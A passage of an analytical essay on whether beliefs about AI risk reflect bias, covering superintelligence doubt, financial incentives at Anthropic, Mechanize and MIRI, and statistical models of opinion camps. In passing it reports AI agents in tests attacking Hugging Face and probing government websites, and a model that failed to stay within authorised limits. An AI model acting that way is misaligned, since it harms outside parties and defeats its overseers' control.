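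They have also made predictions that could count against them. One is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This seems to be holding so far. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on results from Metaculus and elsewhere, finds that bots are more accurate than the public and close to Metaculus's community forecasts, but still behind the best human forecasters.

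If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about election forecasting holds, that won't be very strong evidence for their view, because even a superintelligence might be unable to forecast elections much better than a good team of people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that we shouldn't expect miracles from better forecasters, though ordinary gains remain possible. Suppose the prediction has a 95% chance of holding until 2030 if AI is a normal technology, and a 70% chance if superintelligence is on its way. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.4 in favour of normal technology if the prediction holds, but 6 against it if the prediction fails. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore taken a real risk, since a failure would count against their view much more than a success would support it.

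Their view has also become somewhat more cautious. In September 2025 they said the framework would still apply if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says it is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI repeatedly improving itself. He isn't very worried about that possibility, and he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The concession is still important, because someone who gives such a discontinuity a 30% chance can take reassurance from the framework only for the other 70%.

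### Doubt about superintelligence

Many optimists may have a simpler reason for their hopeful answers. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argues that most of them "are superintelligence skeptics" and not really optimists about AI. They see AI as the latest Silicon Valley hype, and differ from the industry's critics mainly in liking the hype more. Yglesias notes that people had the same arguments about cryptocurrency, social media and the metaverse.

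If he is right, these optimists' answers have an honest common cause. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 30% chance of causing catastrophe. That puts the risk at 1.5%. This person can agree with pessimists that values are fragile and corrigibility is hard, and still have a low p(doom).

For the same reason, doubt about superintelligence doesn't explain why someone would be hopeful about everything. It is a reason to think a sudden takeoff and human extinction less likely, but not a reason to think that developers can easily teach values to an AI, that governments can design good rules, or that AI will raise wages. Yglesias says that the sceptics disagree about such matters. Some worry about algorithmic bias or the power of big companies, while others are excited about making money from startups.

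Doubt about superintelligence should also lower a person's hopes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fit Yglesias's description fairly well, since they expect AI to do less good in the near future than its promoters claim. Andreessen fits it badly because he expects AI to surpass electricity and microchips in importance, and an AI that helped cure every disease would be hard to dismiss as hype.

Not everyone who rejects the pessimists' conclusion is sceptical about AI's capabilities. In his 2026 essay *2023*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains why he is not a "doomer". He writes that by 2023 he had realised that real AI, rather than just another statistical method, might be on the horizon. This falls short of expecting superintelligence, but it makes doubt about AI's capabilities a less likely explanation of his view.

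Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of it. He strongly believes a good future is possible, but thinks the whole industry will probably have to change course to reach it. His mixed answers suggest that someone who believes in superintelligence can still be hopeful about AI, but that the belief makes it harder to be hopeful about everything.

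We can check whether doubt explains an optimist's view by asking them to suppose that superintelligence will arrive in ten years. If their p(doom) rises from 1% to 30%, doubt was probably the main reason for the low figure. If it stays at 1% because they think something so intelligent would surely be kind, we should examine that reason instead. We can then ask them to suppose that superintelligence will never arrive. Their hopes of interstellar travel should fall, perhaps along with some of their enthusiasm for building AI quickly.

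### What liking technology explains

People who like technology tend to expect good things from AI and notice the drawbacks of restricting it. This could explain why Andreessen finds his preferred policy best by so many standards. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, points out that his firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he wrote about AI saving the world. His enthusiasm for both suggests that he may welcome new technologies in general, though the firm's investments would also explain his enthusiasm.

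Liking technology can't be enough to make someone an optimist about AI risk, because many pessimists like it too. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to Andreessen on the blog of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, praises him for inventing the browser and predicting the spread of software. But it criticizes his argument against extinction risk for making a remarkable number of questionable assumptions in one sentence.

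People may also like technology because it has usually turned out well. Andreessen argues that new machines have repeatedly caused panics about unemployment, and that jobs and wages grew anyway. If that record is accurate, it is a fair reason to start out hopeful about jobs, but a much weaker reason to be hopeful about avoiding extinction, because nobody would be alive to study a record that included one.

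The record also has to include the warnings that came true. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, which documents past panics about technology. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail.

We could test whether liking technology drives a person's answers by asking which technologies they think have done more harm than good. Andreessen grants that many have led to bad outcomes, but Jacobs complains that he doesn't list the harmful ones as he lists the successes. An optimist who favours nuclear power but thinks social media was a mistake is evidently judging technologies one at a time. If an optimist likes every technology, their approval of AI is very weak evidence about AI.

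We could also describe a danger without mentioning machines. Suppose a secretive organisation can plan better than any government, copies its best workers at almost no cost and pursues an aim that nobody has checked. An optimist who finds this alarming, but isn't worried about an AI with the same abilities and aim, should be able to say what makes the AI safer. They might answer that people can switch it off, which is relevant if they have reason to believe it. It isn't relevant that the AI is only a computer program, because the description already specifies what the program can do.

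A survey could test the effect across many people by asking for their views on superintelligence, corrigibility and unrelated technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Suppose that, among people who equally doubt superintelligence, 80% of those who like the other technologies think corrigibility is easy, compared with 50% of those who don't. Liking technology might explain the difference of 30 percentage points, but doubt about superintelligence can't, because both groups share it equally.

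Knowledge might also explain the difference, if engineers tend to like technology and understand AI better than most people. The survey should therefore compare people with similar technical experience. If the difference disappeared among them, knowledge would be the better explanation. If it remained, engineers who like nuclear power and think AI is easy to correct would need to justify that judgment, as would engineers who dislike nuclear power and think AI is hard to correct.

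## Beliefs that match the believer's income

Andreessen thinks the world should build AI quickly, and his firm makes money when it does. Many people with opinions about AI risk are in a similar position, including pessimists whose employers exist to warn about it. These cases fit Lewis's original form of the heuristic, in which one option comes out best by two standards. The standards here are what is good for the world and what earns the believer money, rather than the arts and human welfare as in Oliver's case.

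Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Its leaders say AI could be catastrophic, but they still build it. They argue that a developer who is worried about AI should compete at the frontier, building models about as capable as any that exist. Competing there also earns Anthropic its revenue.

### Anthropic's argument for competing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. Many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

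Anthropic conceded that research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for research, then released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A second argument is about influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

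The case also depends on the premise that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

### How surprising the match is

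Instead of building the most capable models, a worried researcher could study smaller models, test other companies' models, campaign for regulation, or run a company that stays a step behind the leaders. If safety and revenue were unrelated, the chance that the same option would be best for both would be one in five, so a match wouldn't be very surprising. A match is more likely than that because customers pay for capable models and researchers need capable models to study. The match alone is therefore weak evidence of bias.

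Anthropic's research argument supports having models near the frontier, but a company six months behind could study most of the same problems. Gwern has said that a 2022 conversation with Amodei left him believing Anthropic would release only second-best models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had the same impression. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than the best models then available. Some employees have replied that holding back was the strategy at the time but never a commitment.

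Anthropic needs the argument about influence to justify leading. Amodei says the Race to the Top also works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends on how much extra influence it brings compared with how much it speeds up everyone else.

Suppose leading in AI development lowers the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points through influence and raises it by two through speed. Leading is then worthwhile, but if we swap the two figures, it does harm. Nobody has measured either effect, so an honest person could arrive at either pair of figures, and a slight preference for one answer would be enough to decide the matter. We should expect income to affect a sincere person's beliefs most in cases like this.

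### The critics and the replies

Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs at the University of Baltimore, expressed the suspicion almost in Lewis's terms. In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, a February 2026 opinion piece for RealClearMarkets, he asks whether the company's altruism and its strategic interest are "aligned a bit too neatly". But he overstates Anthropic's position when he takes a passage in its constitution to mean that only Anthropic's own laboratories deserve trust at the frontier. The passage refers to safety-focused developers in general.

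Another critic calls Anthropic's early researchers "moderate accelerationists" and says the problem began before the company existed. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic, a competitor. The critic thinks each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that no safety research since could make up for it.

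An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 called this account one-sided and disputed several of its factual claims. Another reader objected to its reasoning, arguing that if worried people avoid frontier work, the main effect is that unworried people do it instead, and progress slows only a little.

The second reply is fairly strong today, when several companies could carry on without Anthropic. It is weaker for the years around GPT-3, when far fewer groups were training models on that scale, because people who helped start the race can't cite it as their original reason for joining.

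The heuristic also applies to some of Amodei's beliefs more than others. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so the company's revenue can't explain why he first thought AI was dangerous. His belief that worried people should build frontier models is more open to suspicion, because members of the founding team were already building the largest language models at OpenAI, and the belief implied that they should continue. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in 2023, when it said of its forecast of rapid progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

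Some people have tried to protect themselves from this bias. The employee who joined in 2021 wrote down in advance what would make them quit, and resolved not to count their pay or the donations they had pledged as a reason to stay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

Jaan Tallinn did invest, and he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, and that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when such investments should pay best. This is a sensible hedge, but Dai's opinion of Anthropic is easier to trust because he has less at stake.

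### Actions that cost money

We can learn more about a company's beliefs from what it gives up than from what it publishes. A costly action is evidence of real worry to the extent that a company interested only in profit would be less likely to take it. (It isn't evidence that the worry is correct, since people make sacrifices for false beliefs too.)

Several AI companies gave up training time or a planned release in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in September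 after its agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Each of these decisions caused a delay in a close race. But a company that cared only about profit might also have made them, because agents that attack strangers bring lawsuits, and few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than a two-week pause because the model was close to release and would soon have earned money. A pause that outlasted the publicity, or continued after a rival had taken the lead, would be even better evidence.

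Anthropic also made a decision in the other direction. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

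A company worried about AI risk could have made this change in good faith. If pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful developer, the frontier argument supports carrying on. However, a promise to pause requires no sacrifice until it applies, so we would also expect a company that never meant to keep it to withdraw it as the race gets closer. The change still allows for a pause when Anthropic is well ahead, but that condition will seldom be met in a close race.

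Anthropic now publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and hopes they will act as a "forcing function" on its departments. Missing a public goal is embarrassing, but much less damaging to the company than stopping.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a worried company had an 80% chance of pausing its riskier training, and a company interested only in profit had a 50% chance. The pause then multiplies the odds that Anthropic is really worried by 1.6. If the worried company had a 45% chance of dropping the pledge and the other had a 90% chance, dropping it halves those odds. Together the two decisions multiply the odds by 0.8, so they nearly cancel out. Someone who thinks the pledge was always naive will get a higher multiplier, and someone who thinks the incidents left Anthropic no choice but to pause will get a lower one.

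An individual's sacrifice can be easier to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei agrees with Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differs only about what to do. Coxon gave up his job, while Amodei's answer lets him keep his. Amodei may still be right, but their disagreement shows that someone can believe in the danger without accepting the frontier strategy.

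### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Infobae noted that an actual slowdown depends on others. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice commercial advantage.

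A company worried about AI risk has an honest reason to ask for coordination through rules that apply to everybody. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each would rather race than be the only one to stop.

A leading company might ask for the same rules to keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning. He adds that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already confidentially submitted a draft filing for such a sale.

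Karpf's point about the share sale is harder to answer, because Anthropic could postpone the sale without any rival's agreement. The company could reply that it needs the money to stay at the frontier. That may be true, but the frontier argument is the belief in question, so it can't also prove that the belief is honest.

Not all the evidence fits the suspicion that a leading company would call for a slowdown to protect its lead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, but also the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's lead.

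By November the proposals had become more demanding. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The company furthest ahead would probably reach such a limit first, so if Anthropic is still leading, the rule could hurt it more than its rivals. If Anthropic kept supporting the limits after they began to constrain it, that would be good evidence that its worry isn't just a business strategy. Amodei still considers a pause or a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be easier to test if Anthropic named the evidence that would persuade it.

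### How a warning can be good for business

Unlike most companies, AI companies may benefit from warning that their product could kill everyone, because the warning also implies that the product works. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes that investors may conclude that a technology is worth a lot if it could destroy the world. He adds that a company can then present itself as the safe alternative to its dangerous competitors.

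Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". Quartz thought that Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI also served as a positioning statement. The release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic said could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, shows why concern about risk is hard to separate from commercial interest. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the company limited the model to selected partners. It presumably gave up sales, but it also told the public that it had built something too powerful to sell freely.

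However, some warnings make poor advertising. Infobae reports that Amodei admitted Anthropic had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, and blamed them partly on the company's failure to filter out broken training environments. He also said people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. A customer could take either admission as a reason to buy elsewhere. A company that warned only for publicity would emphasize its models' power and say as little as possible about its own mistakes.

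Regulation can also benefit large companies financially. If a law requires tests and audits that cost each developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half. Sheehan argues in RealClearMarkets that strict regulation would for this reason be "less a brake than a moat" for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to be able to block dangerous models, which goes further than requiring audits. That power could stop a small rival, but it could equally stop Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable.

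Other critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite, saying it lobbied to weaken SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, and later laws too. If regulation simply protected well-funded companies from competitors, Anthropic should have wanted those laws to be strict. The two complaints could both be true if, as Karpf suggests, Anthropic supports only the kind of regulation that gives it an advantage. His explanation can be tested, because it predicts that Anthropic will support duties it already meets and oppose those that would burden it more than its competitors. The speed limit in the November proposal looks like an exception, though it is only a proposal so far.

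Anthropic's rivals also have convenient opinions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had said a day earlier that no single company should decide the pace. That principle is reasonable, and it also suits a company that doesn't want to follow Anthropic's lead.

### Mechanize and MIRI

In the dispute over Mechanize and MIRI, each side could point to the other's income. When Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize called the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable, one reader found the arguments reasonable but hard to trust. The company's business is automating human work, so its founders profit if people stop worrying about AI. Another reader answered that MIRI depends on donors who fear catastrophe. If Yudkowsky and Soares announced that the risk was very low, the donations would probably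 stop and both men might lose their jobs.

A person's financial incentive to hold a belief depends less on their salary than on how much they would lose by changing their mind. Someone who earns $300,000 for warning about AI and could earn the same for building it has almost no financial reason to keep warning. A founder whose shares will be worth either nothing or a billion dollars, depending on how freely companies can develop AI, has a great deal at stake. By this measure, Mechanize's founders have a stronger incentive than Soares or Yudkowsky. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably return to industry. Other commenters thought Yudkowsky could find well-paid work too, though some disputed this.

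Yudkowsky said that a donor gave him cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. The gift makes money a less likely explanation of his views, but he would still lose standing if he announced that his best-known belief was wrong.

Both men also have evidence that the belief came first. Barnett said that he had been arguing against the case for AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he helped found Mechanize. Yudkowsky's change of mind about alignment in 2001 went against what MIRI's main backer was then paying for. The simplest explanation in each case is that the belief led to the job, since people are more likely to choose work that fits what they expect from AI.

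Income can still sustain a belief that began for other reasons. Barnett argued that if he had only wanted money, he could have stayed silent or started a company with a reputation for safety. A commenter replied that this is good evidence against deliberate deception but weak evidence against self-deception, because people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. To test for self-deception, we would need to know how each man has responded to evidence that emerged after he began receiving the money.

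Barnett thinks that friends and colleagues influence people's views much more than money does, and points out that some billionaires campaign for higher taxes on the rich. If he is right, checking incomes will miss most of the bias. An unpaid volunteer whose friends are all pessimists may find it harder to become an optimist than a well-paid researcher with friends on both sides would.

The same questions apply to anyone hired to check on AI companies. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators that Amodei wants to embed at Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees sitting next to them, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company. An evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to report on it gently. Evaluators would have just as strong a reason if the company's investors funded higher salaries for them. Government funding would help, as would a rule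 against evaluators joining the company for some years afterwards.

### Researchers who enjoy machine learning

Pleasure can influence beliefs in the same way as money. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and is pessimistic about the AI companies' plans, says that many safety researchers have a background in machine learning and enjoy it. He is not surprised that they often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause in AI development could end that research, so he wonders whether those who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or for the sake of their careers.

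A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that people who only wanted enjoyable work could find it in many other places. He said some of his colleagues often raise concerns that their current work or their team's strategy isn't focused enough on existential risk, and that he would be shocked if half of them didn't strongly want to reduce it. He knows these people and Dickens mostly doesn't, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he is defending their sincerity, and a researcher can sincerely want to prevent catastrophe and still overrate the method they enjoy.

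The match also has an innocent explanation. People tend to be good at what they enjoy, so machine-learning research may be the most useful thing a particular researcher can do, even if it isn't the most useful thing anyone can do. We can separate the two claims by asking the researcher how a stranger with no technical training should spend a million dollars on AI safety. If they suggest a campaign for regulation, they are probably judging their own work by their abilities. If they suggest spending it all on more machine-learning research, they are making Oliver's claim and need to compare that research with the alternatives.

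The order of events helps less here than it did with Barnett and Yudkowsky. Many researchers learned machine learning before they thought about AI risk, so they enjoyed the work before they formed beliefs about what would reduce that risk. The most informative cases are people who changed their work after changing their minds, such as an engineer who came to think policy mattered more and took a policy job they liked less.

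### Rewards that arrive gradually

It can be hard to say whether the belief or the income came first, because both can develop gradually. In The Batch, Ng says he has seen people make a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receive some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, he says, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Such a person could truthfully say they held a version of the belief before any reward, but the rewards may account for most of its present strength.

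The same thing could happen to an optimist. An economist who publicly doubts that AI will destroy many jobs might get invitations to speak to executives, and might sound more certain at each event. Ng has interests of his own, since his company teaches people to use AI and he strongly and openly supports open-source models, which strict safety laws could restrict. He also warns that motives are hard to guess in any particular case, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

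When a belief has grown gradually, we can compare when it grew with when the evidence and the rewards arrived. Suppose a commentator's p(doom) was 5% in 2022, 20% in 2024 and 60% in 2026. The commentator may have been responding to evidence if the increases followed the release of more capable models and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but the rewards are a better explanation if the increases followed a book contract and a lecture tour. For an optimist whose estimate fell over the same years, we would look at what they were reading and who was paying them each time it dropped.

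## What the existence of opposed camps shows

Income, temperament and friends can bias an individual's beliefs about AI. Pessimists and optimists also form camps, whose members tend to agree with each other on many questions. Some philosophers think the existence of two opposed camps is evidence against both. They developed this argument about American politics, where people who want stricter gun laws also tend to want a higher minimum wage, although the two issues seem largely unrelated.

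### If one camp is right, the other is anti-reliable

Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, argues that neither American liberals nor American conservatives are likely to be the "true cluster", his term for a group of people who are good at finding the truth and so would tend to agree even on unrelated questions. The existence of such a group wouldn't explain why another large group holds the opposite beliefs. People who are bad at finding the truth should give answers that have nothing to do with the truth, and Huemer thinks it implausible that many people are drawn towards falsehood.

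Joshi compares politics to a difficult physics exam, with two options for each question, taken by physicists and members of the public. The physicists' answers will cluster around the truth. Everyone else will guess, so they will get about half the questions right and their answers will vary widely. The physicists needn't worry that most people disagree with them.

Suppose everyone in a second large group gives the same wrong answer to each of the nine questions. Guessing can't explain this, because only one guesser in 512 would get them all wrong. The group is anti-reliable, meaning it is wrong more often than guessing would be. If liberals are right on every issue that divides them from conservatives, conservatives must be anti-reliable on those issues, and vice versa. Joshi thinks it is hard to find a psychologically realistic explanation for such anti-reliability. More likely, neither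 side is right on every issue and something other than the truth produced both sets of opinions, so members of both should become less confident.

Joshi's evidence that the camps exist is a survey of 406 people, recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. They rated their agreement with statements on nine issues, including abortion, carbon taxes, immigration and policing. The correlation between support for a higher minimum wage and the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans was 0.44, about the same as the correlation between height and weight among male college students, which he puts at around 0.4.

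Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation. Here this combination, roughly a scale from left to right, accounted for 44.2% of the variation in all nine answers. If the answers had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only about 11%.

The clustering is strong by the standards of social science, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. If every pair of issues were equally correlated, an explained share of 44.2% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37. Many people therefore hold a mixture of opinions, and Joshi's challenge doesn't apply to them. It applies most to people who hold all of one side's opinions with high confidence.

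### How a whole camp could be wrong about AI

A pessimist who claims to be right about all nine of Heninger's questions has to explain how optimists got all nine wrong. This is easy if the answers all depend on one premise, because a mistake about that premise could mislead optimists on every question, just as a wrong figure for the moon's gravity could throw off every calculation that uses it. The pessimist still has to explain the optimists' errors on any questions that don't depend on that premise.

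Joshi considers several explanations that a political partisan might offer. Low intelligence is a poor explanation, because it should make people's answers random, not consistently wrong. A more promising explanation is that the two sides differ in how strongly they react to threats, as some psychologists believe liberals and conservatives do. But that doesn't tell us which side is right unless we also know how dangerous the world is, and therefore how strong a reaction is appropriate.

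The same explanation works better for AI than for politics, because each question about AI risk has a gloomy answer and a hopeful one. A hopeful person will be wrong about every question whose true answer is gloomy. If all nine true answers are gloomy, that person will be perfectly anti-reliable without being drawn towards falsehood.

A pessimist who uses this explanation still has to defend the claim that all nine true answers are gloomy. If the questions are independent and each has even odds, the chance of that is one in 512. An optimist can use the same explanation in reverse, saying that gloomy people are wrong about everything because the truth is hopeful. The explanation would account for the other camp's errors, but it gives neither camp a reason to think those errors exist.

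Joshi doesn't rule out anti-reliability. He discusses the finding that the public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits and employment. Our intuitions about these subjects may come from ancestors who lived in small groups, which would explain why those intuitions mislead us about modern economies. Similarly, a pessimist could say that people's experience of machines has taught them to expect tools, which will mislead them about AI. This is a good start, but the pessimist needs to show that it explains the optimists' answers about governance as well as those about machines.

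### Hedden's reply

Hedden thinks that belonging to one of two opposed camps should make people more confident that they are right about everything. He first points out that Huemer and Joshi look only at questions the camps disagree on. But liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal and that the United States shouldn't launch a nuclear strike on Britain. Nobody lists these as political issues because they aren't in dispute. A camp could therefore be wrong about every disputed issue and still be right about most political questions.

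Hedden uses a simple model, based on the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's work on voting, to explain why people who are wrong would form a camp instead of scattering. In the model, a large population answers a list of independent yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves, and each has the same better-than-even chance of getting any question right. Whether one of them gets a question right does not depend on how the others answer it or on how that person does on the other questions. Everyone else picks an opinion leader at random from among the independent thinkers and copies all of that leader's answers.

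Suppose independent thinkers answer ten questions and are right 60% of the time. The chance that a given thinker gets all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, which is low but higher than the chance of any other particular set of answers. A set with one specified error has a probability of 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.4%, and each further error makes a set less likely. In a large enough population, more independent thinkers will therefore give the completely correct set than any other.

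Followers form camps around whatever their leaders happened to believe. If we find two camps, Hedden says, we should infer that one consists of followers and the other of independent thinkers who have clustered around the truth. Someone who gives either camp's most common set of answers may not know which kind of camp they are in, but their chance of being right about everything has risen from 0.6% to about 50%.

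The person's confidence in each disputed answer should nevertheless fall from 60% to about 50%. The disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong, depending on whether the person is in the independent camp. The person can be almost certain of the answers both camps share, because one of the two camps is right about everything.

So Hedden's disagreement with Joshi is smaller than it first seems. The model gives little support to a pessimist who is 95% sure of each disputed answer, because it recommends about 50% confidence unless there is further evidence about which camp is right. Hedden thinks such evidence often exists. It includes the arguments and data on each question, and people can also consider whether they worked out their answers themselves or took them from someone else.

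He also says that following a leader isn't necessarily irrational. In his model, the leader is as likely to be right as anyone else, so a follower's answers are as accurate on average as an independent thinker's, but they add no new information about what is true.

### The model in a small field

Hedden assumes the population is large enough that the most probable set of answers is also the most common. That is reasonable for American voters. If 250 million people answered nine questions independently, each with a 60% chance of getting any question right, about 2.5 million would get all nine right. For any one question, about 1.7 million would miss only that one. Far fewer people have studied AI risk closely, so the assumption may not hold for them.

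Among 1,000 independent thinkers with the same accuracy, we should expect about 10 to get all nine questions right. There are nine possible sets of answers with exactly one error, and we should expect about seven thinkers to give each of them. These numbers are so close that chance can easily reverse their order. The completely correct set has only about a 30% chance of being the single most popular.

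Even if the fully correct set of answers is the most common one, only 10 people in 1,000 hold it, which is too few for anybody to notice as a camp. Suppose another 200 people copy all nine answers from one persuasive writer. Those 200 will look like a school of thought, while the people who are right about everything will look like a few individuals with unusual opinions. The writer's chance of being right about all nine questions is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so each of the 200 has the same chance, and belonging to a visible camp doesn't raise it to 50%.

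Hedden accepts that the correct cluster needn't be large or prominent. This matters a lot in a small field, because the camps we notice are the large ones, and those are more likely to consist of followers.

Greater accuracy would produce a larger correct camp but make an opposed camp harder to explain. The table shows the effect of rising accuracy. The last column gives the chance that an opinion leader, who is as accurate as everyone else, gets at least seven of the nine questions wrong.

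| Accuracy on each question | People out of 1,000 who get all nine right | People who give each set with one error | Chance that a leader gets seven or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 40 | 17 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 134 | 34 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 387 | 43 | 0.0003% |

At 90% accuracy, well over a third of the independent thinkers would form a large camp around the truth. But a leader that accurate would almost never be wrong about seven questions, so we could not explain a rival camp that disagrees about nearly everything, which is Huemer and Joshi's problem again.

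Hedden could reply that the camps also agree on many questions that we haven't listed. A leader with 60% accuracy should be wrong about 40% of questions, so nine disagreements with the truth would be normal if there were about 22 questions of similar difficulty in all. But then only about one independent thinker in 76,000 would be right about all 22. The more questions we add to explain the opposed camp, the larger the population has to be before we should expect anyone to be right about everything.

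The model also depends on independent thinkers being right more than half the time. Hedden calls this a minimal assumption, and for many political questions it may be. It is less safe for questions about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If independent thinkers were right only 40% of the time, about 10 in 1,000 would get all nine questions wrong, and that would be the most probable set of answers, so independent thinkers would cluster around false beliefs.

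The spread of answers in and around a camp may help to show how it formed. If independent thinkers cluster around the truth, many of them should get one or two answers wrong. In the example with 1,000 people, about 60 make one error and about 160 make two. Followers who copy everything should give exactly the same answers, with few people one or two answers away. If 200 pessimists gave the same nine answers and hardly anyone gave eight of the nine, copying would be a good explanation. Hedden warns that the difference between the two patterns would disappear if followers copied only most of their leader's answers, which is probably more realistic.

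### Two viewpoints among 111 experts

Some evidence suggests that AI experts form camps, though it is weaker than Joshi's evidence about American politics. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics and about 16% worked in industry. Only about 9%, roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey.

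People who expect AI to have no goals also tend to think that people can always switch it off. People with both beliefs see AI as a controllable tool, and they tend to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

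These correlations don't establish that there are two separate groups of people. Field linked two beliefs in his network if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He also chose the beliefs with the strongest correlations, which makes the experts look more consistent than they would on a list fixed in advance. The same network could appear if most experts held mixed views and a few held very consistent ones.

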